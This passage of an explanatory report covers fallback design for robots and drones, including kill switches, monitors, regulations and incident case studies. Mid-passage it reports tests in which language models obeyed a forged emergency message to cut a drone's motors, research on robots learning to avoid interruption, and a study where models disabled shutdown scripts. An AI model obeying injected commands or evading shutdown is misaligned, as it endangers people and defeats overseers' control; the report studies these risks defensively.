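| One unit with one inhibit | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two units with one inhibit each | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| One unit with three inhibits | 0.000001 | 0.0297 |
| Two units with three inhibits each | 0.000002 | 0.0009 |

A crewed rocket needs a second unit to protect people on the ground if the first fails to fire, and inhibits in series to protect the crew from an accidental firing.

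The calculation assumes that all three inhibits are working at lift-off. If one has already failed closed without anyone knowing, only two are left, so NASA recommends monitoring them. The Space Force, which sets the rules for launch sites, doesn't require monitoring of the fire inhibits in flight, because an accidental explosion then wouldn't threaten the public or the ground crew. It also allows the arming switch to be part of the ground equipment, where it protects the people preparing the rocket but not the people inside it.

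The software needs a similar change for crewed missions. According to NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024), the uncrewed version generally treats failing to destroy the rocket as worse than destroying it unnecessarily, so a single unrecoverable software error can trigger termination. Crewed missions generally require that no single fault can trigger it, which is less demanding than the two-fault requirement for the explosive circuits.

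The designers also have to consider whether to delay termination so that the crew capsule can escape, and whether to let a person override the system. In the earlier example, the impact point would move another 12 kilometres during a three-second delay. The operator would have to place the termination line farther from the town, and would lose most or all of the time gained by removing the officer.

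### A simple monitor for a complex controller

A controller can also be unreliable because nobody fully understands how it will behave, as with the neural network mentioned earlier that flew an aircraft under a separate monitor. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, the monitor is a simpler program that checks whether a backup controller could still keep the robot safe. The backup takes over if the safety margin becomes too small. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) presented an early version of this design.

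Consider a drone flying towards a fence at v metres per second. It can brake at b m/s², and the monitor checks it every t seconds. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates towards the fence at a m/s² for the whole interval between two checks. At each check, the monitor must therefore take over unless the distance to the fence is at least

vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b.

The first two terms give the distance covered before the next check, and the last gives the braking distance from the new speed. With v = 12 and a = b = 3, a monitor that checks ten times a second needs 26.4 metres, slightly more than the 24 metres for braking alone. A monitor that checks once a second needs 51 metres.

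The argument holds however badly the network behaves, as long as it can't make the vehicle exceed the assumed acceleration. But the monitor also needs a correct position and working brakes, and it must allow for wind. If the monitor and the network share a satellite receiver, a false position can cause errors in both. The backup must also suit the vehicle. Braking may be enough for a driverless cart, but an aeroplane needs a backup that can fly it.

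### Language models in command of drones

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, tested a related arrangement with language models. A model received a task in ordinary English and requested actions such as taking off or flying to a point. A server outside the model treated each request as untrusted, as it would one from an unknown user, and checked it against limits on height, speed and location before passing it to the autopilot.

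In one test, a real quadcopter flew in a netted cage with a safety pilot standing by. During the flight, a model sent a target 30 metres beyond the fence. The server rejected the target, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. In 110 simulated trials across eleven model configurations, the models received an order to fly 50 kilometres north. They refused in 48 trials and attempted the flight in the other 62, and the server blocked every attempt.

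The checks added a median of 0.12 milliseconds per request, so speed is no reason to leave them out. When the server had no current data on the drone's state, it sensibly refused requests to take off or fly somewhere new but still accepted requests to hold, return or land.

The server was less effective when a dangerous command could also be legitimate. In another test, the models received a forged emergency message with instructions to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The height limit blocked the climb. But cutting the motors is sometimes the right response, so the server returned a warning and a one-time code, and allowed the command if the model repeated it with the code. Some models did, and the simulated drone's motors stopped.

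One model, Grok 4.20, did so in all ten trials with its reasoning mode off and in none of the ten with it on. Ramos Silva and Burke don't generalize from this pair of results, but they conclude that a confirmation offers little protection when the code goes to the model it is supposed to restrain, and they suggest sending it through a separate channel. They also found that the emergency-stop tool's "kill" option initially required no confirmation, although the ordinary motor-cut command did. A model that used the kill option cut the motors while refusing the rest of the forged order.

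Their server shows how a simple monitor can fail to trip. It was supposed to send a drone home when the battery fell to 25 per cent, written in the code as 0.25. But the ArduPilot simulator reported a battery at 77 per cent as 77 instead of 0.77, so the value would not have fallen to 0.25 until the battery was almost empty. The researchers found and corrected the mismatch, but a monitor needs this kind of testing before anyone can call it verified.

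The server ran on a computer away from the drone, so it is not an on-board kill switch. If the link were lost, the drone would be cut off from both the server and the model, and would have only the autopilot's own fallback actions. The researchers wrote the attack tests themselves and ran most of them in simulation. The results show that fixed limits outside a model can block commands the model wrongly sends, but they give little evidence about whether the server would stop an attacker who studies it for weaknesses.

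### Can a robot learn to avoid its kill switch?

Those models did not learn from the server's refusals, but a robot that keeps learning while it works might change its behaviour to avoid interruptions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that lead to more reward. If stops reduce that reward, the robot may learn to avoid situations where they are common.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get a larger reward for fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person stops the robot outside and brings it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors even in good weather, although its owner wanted it to fetch boxes whenever it could.

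Whether this happens depends on how the robot estimates the value of going outside. Suppose that fetching a box is worth 10, an interrupted trip is worth 2, and sorting indoors is worth 7. If rain interrupts half the trips, a method called Sarsa learns from the actions that actually follow. It values going outside at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6,

so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning instead uses the best action available at the next step, even if an interruption forces a different one. It values going outside at 10, so the robot continues to go out. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning can be safely interruptible in this sense, and that a modified version of Sarsa can be as well.

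The proof's conditions are difficult to meet on a real robot. The environment must have a finite number of states, the robot must keep trying every action in every state, and the result holds only in the limit of endless learning. An interruption can replace the robot's actions only temporarily, and early on it must sometimes fail so that the robot can learn what would have happened without it. The probability of interruption can approach certainty, but only slowly. Nobody would accept a kill switch that sometimes failed to stop a drone heading for a motorway, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator.

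The remedy also has a practical drawback. A safely interruptible robot learns as if interruptions did not exist, so the warehouse robot keeps going out in the rain and somebody has to stop it each time. A drone trained the same way might keep approaching its fence. The kill switch therefore has to work every time, because the robot never learns to avoid needing it.

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi and colleagues studied groups of robots that learn side by side. Interrupting one robot changes what the others experience, so they may adapt to its interruptions even if each uses a method that would be suitable for a robot learning alone. The paper shows that the robots can avoid this if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their training.

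*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot that is unsure whether an action is good has a reason to let a well-informed person stop it. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Letting a person decide is worth 6 on average if that person always allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

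When contact is lost, no person can decide whether the robot should stop, so the on-board kill switch has to decide instead. If it chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring to it is worth 6 − 10e. Above an error rate of 40 per cent, the robot in this example would do better to ignore it. Frequent false trips can therefore give a learning robot a reason to evade the switch, as well as interrupting missions.

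A language model may interfere with a shutdown even if it doesn't learn while operating. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues (2025) gave models a series of simple tasks on a computer and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish, even when instructed not to interfere. The experiment involved files on a computer, not a robot, and it doesn't establish why the models did this. But it gives a practical reason not to store a kill switch as a program that the controller can edit. A separate circuit prevents this kind of interference only if the controller can't reset it, and Husarion's default setting lets the robot's main computer reset the circuit.

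## When is it better to carry on than to shut down?

The best reaction depends on how likely each possible fault is and on how much harm each action would do if that fault were real. Decision theorists combine the two in an expected loss. For an action a,

expected loss of a = Σ P(s | checks) × cost(a, s).

Here s is a possible state of the robot, P(s | checks) is the probability of that state given the self-check results, and Σ sums over all the states. The best action has the smallest total.

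Suppose the quarry drone has lost contact, and either its radio alone has failed or the whole vehicle is failing. These costs are illustrative, in arbitrary units:

| Action | Only the radio has failed | The vehicle is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Terminate | 100 | 100 |
| Return | 1 | 2,000 |

Termination destroys the drone over nearly empty ground, which costs 100 in either state. A healthy drone that returns has only wasted a flight, but a failing one may come down on the village between the quarry and home. If p is the probability that the vehicle is failing, returning costs on average

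(1 − p) × 1 + p × 2,000 = 1 + 1,999p.

This is less than 100 when p is below 99/1,999, or about 4.95 per cent. A drone with a 94 per cent chance of being healthy should still terminate, because a wrong return is so much worse than a wrong termination.

The self-checks matter because they change p. Suppose that the vehicle is failing in 1 per cent of lost links, and that a self-check raises an alarm on 90 per cent of failing drones and 5 per cent of healthy ones. Among drones with an alarm, the share that are really failing is

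(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 per cent.

Among drones without an alarm, it is about 0.1 per cent. A drone over the quarry should terminate its flight if it has an alarm and return if it does not, even though most of the alarms are false.

### How the place changes the answer

If termination costs T, a healthy return costs R and a failing return costs F, returning is better while p is below

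(T − R) / (F − R).

All three costs depend on what is underneath the drone and along its route home. Here are some more illustrative values:

| Where contact is lost | T | R | F | Return if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the quarry, with a village on the way home | 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.95% |
| Over a crowd | 1,500 | 1 | 2,000 | 75% |
| Over the sea, with a town on the way home | 20 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.95% |
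| Over the sea, with home on a ship | 20 | 1 | 25 | 79% |
| Near a hostile border | 100 | 1 | 20,000 | 0.5% |

Over a crowd, shutting down is likely to injure someone, so the drone should try to leave unless it is very probably failing. Over the sea, the wreck is unlikely to hurt anyone, and how readily the drone should ditch depends on its route home. If the route crosses a town, it should ditch at a slight suspicion of failure. If home is a ship, a failing drone will probably fall into the water anyway, so it may as well try to get back. Near a border, the serious danger is that a failing drone might stray across and be mistaken for an attack.

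In this example, a drone without an alarm should return in all five places, but one with an alarm should return only from the crowd or to the ship.

Neither PX4 nor ArduPilot carries out this calculation in flight, so in choosing the settings, the owner implicitly judges how much harm each reaction could do. A single reaction for a whole flight over a quarry and the busy road beside it is likely to be wrong over one of them. A designer could give the drone a map of the potential harm at each location, but the map wouldn't show a crowd that gathered after take-off.

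### Saving the vehicle or protecting the boundary

ArduPilot's standard failsafes are meant to save the aircraft, whereas the Outback Challenge set is meant to crash it if there is any risk of it leaving its permitted airspace.

In the formula's terms, the competition's organisers gave F a very large value. As F grows, the threshold approaches zero, so even a slight chance of an escape justifies crashing the aircraft. The actual settings are less extreme. An aircraft that loses only its ground-station link still flies home, even though it might have an undetected fault that will carry it over the boundary. A designer who took "any risk" literally would have to keep the aircraft on the ground or terminate every flight at the first missed heartbeat.

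The standard set has the opposite weakness. It makes sense over an empty field, where the aircraft is the most valuable thing at risk, but near an airport, an autopilot that keeps trying to bring a faulty drone home may endanger an airliner.

### How drone regulators separate contingency from emergency

Regulators in many countries use a method called SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, to approve complex drone flights. It separates situations in which the crew should try to recover the flight from those in which they should end it. Slides on version 2.5 by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out three levels:

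| Situation | Procedures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Standard | The planned flight |
| Abnormal situation | Contingency | Return home, take manual control, or land at a site chosen beforehand |
| Emergency | Emergency | Land as soon as possible, or terminate the flight |

In an abnormal situation, the crew can no longer follow standard procedures, but people on the ground and in other aircraft are not in immediate danger. According to a UK glossary hosted by Dronedesk, the crew must then try to regain control of the operation as soon as practicable.

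An emergency begins with "loss of control of the operation". Under guidance from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, control is lost when at least one of these is true: the outcome depends largely on chance, no contingency procedure could handle the situation, or people are in grave and imminent danger of being killed.

Under these definitions, a lost link isn't necessarily an emergency. A drone that flies home by itself, as its operator planned, is carrying out a contingency procedure, and the operation can still be in control even though no one is controlling the drone.

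Each level also has its own space. *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes a flight volume where the operator plans to fly and a contingency volume around it. The ground risk buffer lies beyond both, and is where the drone should come down if it leaves the contingency volume while out of control. The PX4 autopilot implements these boundaries as two-layer geofences, and doesn't allow flight termination as the response to crossing the inner one.

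Under SORA, operators weigh the possible harms mostly at the planning stage. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out ten steps, one of which gives the flight a ground risk class from 1 to 10. The class depends on the drone's size and top speed and on how many people live or gather beneath the operational volume and the buffer. The operator therefore has to consider people on the ground before the flight, when there is time to choose another route.

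The definition of an emergency is harder to apply on board. A pilot may be able to judge that the outcome now depends on luck, but a drone without contact can only compare measurements with limits. Its designer has to choose measurable signs of an emergency, such as crossing a geofence or going a long time without a position fix. These signs don't always match the danger, since a healthy drone blown just over the outer geofence may pose little risk, while one about to fail over a school may still be well inside it.

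### What counts as safe for a car or a ship

In the rules for automated road vehicles, the corresponding target is the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The vehicle might stop in its lane or move out of traffic first.

The word "minimal" matters because stopping can still leave considerable risk. On a motorway lane with one car every four seconds, a vehicle stopped for ten minutes is in the path of 150 drivers, who must each notice it or the queue behind it. Driving another 600 metres to a lay-by at 15 metres per second would take 40 seconds. Driving on is better if the brakes, steering and sensors are likely to last that long, so the vehicle has to detect what has failed before it can determine which condition has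 the least risk.

The new international code for autonomous ships doesn't assume that a ship should stop. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, published its text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code requires each ship to have an operational envelope, which is a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely, including the area, the weather, the traffic and the radio coverage. It then distinguishes several stages:

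| Stage | What has happened | What the ship should do |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system is outside its own limits, but the ship as a whole is still within its envelope | Continue |
| Fallback state | The ship can't stay within its envelope | Carry out a response planned in advance, then recover |
| Beyond the fallback state | The planned response hasn't contained the problem | Activate a contingency plan |

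The term "contingency" may confuse readers who know the drone rules. Under SORA, contingency procedures are the mild response that comes before an emergency, whereas a ship's contingency plan takes over when its fallback state is no longer enough.

The operator must monitor the link's quality and have measures ready for a disconnection, "including entering a fallback state when necessary". The code's chapter on connectivity does not set a timeout or prescribe a manoeuvre. A ship that loses contact in mid-ocean might therefore hold its course within its envelope, while losing contact in a harbour entrance could put it outside that envelope.

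The fallback state must not create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, since each has its own weakness at sea. An anchor holds only in shallow enough water, and a ship that stops its engines in a strong current will drift. The code requires that the ship be able to drop anchor in a fallback state, either by itself or by remote command, and that its machinery tolerate a lost connection.

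### Where the rules stand

The ship code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It applies to cargo ships, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. It does not cover warships or government ships on non-commercial service.

Governments plan to collect experience with this version before they agree on a mandatory one. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the IMO expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The 2032 date could change after a review, included in the IMO's road map, of whether the code is mature enough.

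The main pending US rule for drones is Part 108, the FAA's framework for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Losing the link matters more on these flights because the operator can't see the drone and respond in other ways, such as warning people below it. The FAA published its proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from that date to issue a final rule.

The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the rule's substance was not yet public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline. Until the FAA publishes the text, operators can't know what the rule will require of a drone that loses its link.

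One disputed part of the proposal affects the risk of letting a drone fly home without contact. In some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone. A returning drone might meet such an aircraft when no operator can steer the drone away, so safety would depend on the pilot spotting the drone or on the drone's own sensors. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

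### Doing less instead of stopping

A robot often has better options than carrying on as before or shutting down completely. Suppose the quarry drone can also land where it is. This costs 10 if the drone is healthy, because someone has to climb down and fetch it, and 300 if it is failing, because it may hit a vehicle at the bottom. The expected loss of landing is 10 + 290p, which gives three ranges:

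| Probability that the vehicle is failing | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.53% | Return |
| 0.53% to 31% | Land |
| Above 31% | Terminate |

Without the option to land, the drone should terminate whenever p is above 4.95 per cent. Adding that option raises the threshold to 31 per cent. The drone with the alarm, where p is 15 per cent, should now land, because landing has an expected loss of 55, compared with 100 for termination.

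Holding can be better still because it gives the operator time to regain contact. Suppose the link has an even chance of returning during a short hover, and that the operator can then tell whether the drone is failing. The operator would bring a healthy drone home and terminate a failing one, for an average loss of about 16. If the link doesn't return, the drone lands as before, for an average loss of 55. The average across both outcomes is about 35, so the hover is worthwhile if its own risks add less than 19 to that figure. A failing drone may crash while it waits, and a drone hovering behind a ridge may never regain contact.

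Under PX4, the pilot can take over during this pause by switching flight modes, but not by moving the sticks. For operators who fly several drones from one station, PX4 can be set to switch a manually flown drone to hold, without an alarm, when it loses the pilot's signal. This avoids repeated warnings about a routine event, but it could make a serious loss of contact easier to miss.

Slowing down is another way to gain time. A slower ground robot needs less room to brake, and at half the speed it hits an obstacle with a quarter of the energy. If one of its two cameras has failed, it might be able to finish its route safely at walking pace. An aeroplane is less able to slow down, since it will stall if it flies too slowly.

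A robot can also stop only the functions that a fault has made unsafe. If a PX4 multirotor drone loses its position estimate while a pilot is flying it in a position-dependent mode, the autopilot stops holding position but still holds altitude. If the altitude estimate has failed too, the autopilot only keeps the drone stable, and the pilot has to control both position and altitude. An agricultural drone without an exact position estimate could likewise shut off its sprayer and still fly home, because a 10-metre error matters more for spraying beside a stream than for flying across a field.

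The ship code applies the same principle to fires. A fire confined to one compartment shouldn't cause a loss of control or force the ship into a fallback state unless that compartment is directly linked to the ship's control. If the compartment is linked, the ship should either remain under control or enter a fallback state. Designers therefore have to arrange the wiring and machinery so that one fire can't disable everything.

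Partial shutdown requires more testing, because every reduced mode adds to the combinations that engineers have to check. A few well-tested levels of shutdown are usually better than a separate response to every fault.

### The case for stopping by default

A fixed stop is simple enough for engineers to test many times and for inspectors to understand, and it needs few working parts. It also applies even when there seems to be a good case for carrying on. An operator with a late delivery may find plausible reasons to treat a particular loss of contact as harmless, and a learned controller rewarded for finishing may be biased the same way. A rule that stops the robot after ten seconds without contact prevents either of them from keeping it running.

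Uncertainty about p is another reason to terminate. If designers have no idea how likely the vehicle is to be failing, terminating limits the worst mistake. In the quarry example, a mistaken termination wastes at most 99, the difference between destroying a healthy drone and bringing it home, while a mistaken return wastes up to 1,900.

But this argument depends on stopping causing little loss. Over the crowd, a mistaken termination causes an avoidable loss of 1,499, compared with 500 for a mistaken return, so the same reasoning favours the return.

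It also becomes weak once there is good evidence about p. Suppose a fleet of quarry drones loses contact 1,000 times, and a drone is really failing in one of those cases. Terminating every time costs 100,000, while returning every time costs 2,999. An owner who keeps seeing healthy drones destroyed is also likely to switch the protection off, so it won't work when a drone is really failing.

Cutting a robot's power takes one switch, but what happens next depends on the robot's speed, load and surroundings. A team that tests the stop only in a flat, empty car park can check that the switch works but learns little about what would happen on a hill.

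### The case for carrying on

Shutting down in the wrong place can strand a robot, block a road or kill someone. An underwater vehicle that floats up when it shuts down is easy to recover in open water but may be lost under ice. A driverless car that stops in a narrow street can block an ambulance, and a drone that cuts its motors can fall on somebody. In each case, carrying on for another minute might get the robot to a place where it can stop safely.

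If a mobile network fails, every car that depends on it may stop at the same time. Traffic can get past one stationary car, but a hundred at major junctions could close a city's roads, including those that recovery crews need. The disruption therefore grows faster than the number of cars, and an engineer who studies one vehicle at a time will underestimate it.

Continuing is also dangerous because the robot has to judge its own fitness, and the part that makes this judgement may be damaged. Errors can grow as the robot continues, as they do in dead reckoning. A human operator might have noticed smoke or an odd vibration that the robot's sensors don't measure, but the operator is no longer in contact with the robot.

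Designers can reduce this danger by limiting how far or how long the robot may continue. PX4 has an optional maximum flight time, intended for places where regulations require one. Once that time is up, the drone returns regardless of its battery estimate. A similar limit can apply when the link is lost. A car could be allowed to drive at most 500 metres to a lay-by, and a ship could hold its course for an hour in open water. When the robot reaches its limit, it switches to a more cautious action.

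The default should therefore depend on the robot. A robot that can stop almost anywhere without harm, as a small warehouse cart usually can, should stop unless there is strong evidence for continuing. A robot that needs power or movement to stay safe should continue, within a tested limit, towards a place where it can stop. Cars fall between these two cases because stopping is harmless in an empty car park but dangerous on a level crossing.

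### Who should set the costs?

The people who choose the reaction often don't bear all the losses it causes. Suppose the quarry operator loses 20 when the drone is destroyed and another 10, through a fine and a higher insurance premium, if it hits the village. If the operator counts only its own losses, terminating costs 20 and a failed return costs 30, so the threshold is 19/29, or about 66 per cent. The villagers would want a threshold of 4.95 per cent or less.

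Making the operator pay for all the damage would bring the two closer together. But a small company may be unable to pay for a death, and payment doesn't undo one. The villagers also have no say when a drone's owner chooses the "return" setting.

For cargo ships, the code gives this role to the government of the country whose flag the ship flies. The ship's designers or owners propose the criteria for judging its safety, and that government must agree to them. The ship's certificate comes with a record that lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it and the planned response, so an investigator can later find out what the government approved. The ship must also have a human master, who is responsible for it in every mode of operation. The master may be unable to intervene when the link is down, so the quality of the government's advance approval matters more.

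The code asks for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, which avoids having to assign a value to a life or an oil spill. Designers are familiar with that benchmark, but it doesn't settle every trade-off. A crew can fight a fire at some risk to themselves, while a fire on an empty ship endangers nobody on board but may be left burning near a port. A drifting ship may also run aground far from its flag state, and the people living on that coast would bear much of the damage.

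A public authority could set the limits that protect outsiders, such as the boundary a wreck must not cross and the places where a vehicle may not stop. Within those limits, the operator could decide how much to risk to save the robot or finish the job. To set sensible limits, the authority would need to know how often links fail and how often the vehicle was working properly when they did. Operators have that data, but they also have an interest in making their vehicles look reliable, so the authority should be able to inspect the original logs.

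## What happened when robots had to decide alone?

Five publicised incidents between 2005 and 2025 show how fallback actions can turn out. They involve a jet, a helicopter, an underwater vehicle and the driverless taxis of two companies. People had lost contact with the robot in only two incidents. In the other three, the link worked, but the robot either reacted before anyone could advise it or stopped and asked for advice.

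A fallback action can go wrong at four points. Detection fails if the robot misses the problem, and diagnosis fails if it detects the problem but misidentifies it. Tree design is at fault if the robot identifies the problem correctly but the rules prescribe a bad response. Execution fails if the rules prescribe a suitable response but the robot doesn't carry it out.

| Robot | Could people reach it? | What it did | What failed |
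|---|---|---|---|
| X-47B jet, July 2013 | Yes | Broke off a landing | Nothing in the reaction |
| Fire Scout helicopter, August 2010 | Only after changing ground stations | Flew away from its base | Probably execution |
| Autosub2 underwater vehicle, February 2005 | No | Stopped under an ice shelf | Tree design, or the power supply |
| Cruise taxi, October 2023 | Yes, but too late | Pulled over with a woman underneath | Diagnosis and tree design |
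| Waymo taxis, December 2025 | Yes, but many cars asked at once | Stopped in the streets | Tree design |

### A jet that broke off its landing

The US Navy used the X-47B, an experimental jet, to test whether a drone could land on an aircraft carrier. On 10 July 2013, the jet landed twice on the USS George H.W. Bush. On its third approach, one of its three navigation computers failed four miles from the deck.

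The aircraft's three computers constantly check one another for faults, according to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013). When two of them detected that the third had failed, the aircraft pulled up and waited for instructions from an operator on the ship. The test team gave up the third landing attempt and sent the aircraft to a NASA airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia, which was closer than its base at Patuxent River, Maryland. Navy officials told Breaking Defense (2013) that the aircraft had broken off the landing without a human command.

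With only two computers left, the X-47B could no longer settle a disagreement between them by majority vote. It might still have landed safely, which would make breaking off the landing a false trip. That mistake would have done little harm, because the aircraft was still flying, its operators were still in contact and a runway was within reach. Wrongly continuing could have ended in a crash on a ship full of people.

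The main loss from the diversion was the third carrier landing. The programme had set itself a minimum of three, FlightGlobal reported, and it missed the third again on 15 July, when another X-47B turned back because of a minor fault in its test instruments. The first aircraft flew home on 8 August. The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, calls the original error minor in *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* and treats the diversion as useful practice, since nobody had operated the X-47B from a diversion airfield before.

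The incident showed that the aircraft could abandon a landing, but not how well it could choose what to do next. If the link had also been down, it would have had to choose for itself between circling, making a new approach and flying ashore.

### A helicopter that flew the wrong way

On 2 August 2010, the Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, near Patuxent River. The helicopter was supposed to fly a stored route over an airfield belonging to the base, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost the link.

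Accounts differ on what the Navy had programmed the helicopter to do when it lost contact. FlightGlobal reports that it was meant to return to base, while Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it was meant to land. Instead, it flew north-west at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said that it was still about 40 miles from the city. Press reports put the distance it travelled at 23 miles (20 nautical miles).

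Operators needed about 30 minutes to regain control of the helicopter, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept it, according to IEEE Spectrum. Nothing on board ended the flight, so it continued until the operators switched to another ground control station, restored the link, and ordered the helicopter to land.

The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights afterwards, then found and corrected a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The Navy said the software had let the aircraft deviate from its programmed procedure, which suggests a failure of execution. The published accounts don't establish whether the helicopter had detected the lost link. If its timer never ran out, this was a failure of detection instead, and the fault was in a different piece of code.

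A separate check on the result could have caught either fault. If the helicopter covered the 23 miles in those 30 minutes, it was flying at about 20 metres per second and getting 1.2 kilometres farther from where it should have been going every minute. A monitor with its own timer and position data could check whether a robot that has lost its link is getting closer to home. It would need exceptions for routes that begin with a detour, such as around a hill. As with the run-time monitors described earlier, an aircraft would also need a backup program that could fly it.

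### An abort under 250 metres of ice

Britain's National Oceanography Centre operated Autosub2, a research submarine with no crew or cable. In February 2005, the submarine made two missions beneath the Fimbulisen, a floating ice shelf in Antarctica. On the first, it travelled about 25 kilometres under the ice and came back. It began the second on 16 February.

The people on the support ship expected to lose contact. They exchanged sound signals with the vehicle while it circled near the ice edge, sent the command to start, and tracked it until it was 3 kilometres away, the normal limit of their equipment. From then on, the vehicle had to handle any fault alone. Silence on the main channel could not tell them whether it had failed, because a working vehicle would also have been silent.

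Autosub2 did have an emergency beacon, which could be picked up much farther away. It normally sent a pulse every ten minutes, but after an abort it sent one every minute. When the ship came back to listen, six hours into the mission, the pulses were a minute apart. The crew located the vehicle by timing the pulses from several places. When they repeated the measurement five days later, the vehicle had not moved.

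In open water, an abort is a good fallback for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). The vehicle drops a weight, rises to the surface and sends its position to the ship. Autosub2 could only rise until it met the ice. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, by Griffiths and Trembanis, reports that it lay beneath 250 metres of ice, some 15 kilometres from the edge. The beacon gave the team a pinpoint location, but the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* records that there was no chance of recovery.

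A board of inquiry tried to find the cause without the wreck. Its findings appear in a report by Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*. The board judged it equally likely that the vehicle had received an abort command from its own systems and that it had lost power. The beacon couldn't settle the question, because a power failure in the release circuit would also have dropped it and started the faster pulses. The board then ranked the stages at which somebody or something had probably introduced the fault:

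| Source of the fault | Probability |
|---|---|
| Manufacture or assembly | 52% |
| Maintenance | 25% |
| Design | 14% |
| Operations | 7% |
| External factors | 1% |

These percentages are expert opinion, not failure rates. Griffiths and Trembanis note that the inquiry asked its experts to agree on one group judgement, a method that can suffer from group-think. The ranking was still useful because it directed attention to the vehicle's many electrical connectors and wires. The board also criticised the operators for having no formal procedure for assessing technical risk, which it considered a major management weakness.

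If an abort command stopped Autosub2, the decision tree was badly designed for use under ice. Stopping there loses the vehicle just as surely as breaking down, so by the expected-loss rule set out earlier, a vehicle that can still move should try to get out, however likely it is to fail on the way. The only exception is very close to the edge of the ice, because Griffiths and Trembanis think a remotely operated vehicle might reach one stranded within a few hundred metres of open water.

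If the power failed, no decision rule could have helped. The board put the chance of a power failure at even odds, so a better rule would have addressed at most about half of the risk. The benefit is smaller still because some of the faults that trigger an abort also stop a vehicle from navigating or steering.

Griffiths and Trembanis show how strongly the surroundings affect the outcome with a fault from 1999. A software bug trapped an earlier Autosub in an oval course, 125 metres by 75, seven hours into a mission in the North Sea. The crew found it easily by the sound of its pinger. As a worked example, one expert estimated the chance that the same bug would lose the vehicle in four settings:

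| Setting | Chance of loss |
|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% |
| Coast | 0.3% |
| Sea ice | 10% |
| Shelf ice | 70% |

The figures are one person's judgement, but the first and last differ by a factor of 700. The figure for shelf ice is below 100 per cent only because a short mission might end before the bug appeared.

A later accident was easier to recover from. A faulty navigation sensor sent Autosub3, the successor, in the wrong direction in the Celtic Sea, where it hit the seabed and became entangled in a discarded fishing net. Its beacon gave the crew an estimated position, and a second ship collected it a few weeks later. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* reports that engineers had repaired it within two months of the loss.

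After losing Autosub2, the operators adopted a formal process for deciding whether to risk a vehicle. The owner first sets an acceptable chance of loss, based on the vehicle's cost and how much use it has already provided. Experts then estimate the actual chance from the vehicle's record of faults and where it is going.

That record shows how often a harmless abort could have been fatal under ice. Autosub3's log for missions 384 to 406, in 2005 and 2006, includes at least three aborts caused by failures of the vehicle's internal data network. In one, the abort mechanism had been unable to communicate with the depth controller for 403 seconds. Engineers traced one set of network failures to badly crimped wiring joints, the kind of assembly fault that the inquiry had ranked first. All of these missions took place in seas without ice, so the crews got the vehicle back.

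Three aborts in 23 missions is a rate of 13 per cent. At that rate, the chance of completing six missions under an ice shelf without an abort would be (20/23)⁶, or about 43 per cent. This only roughly indicates how much reliability mattered, because it ignores the length of each mission and the repairs engineers make as they find faults.

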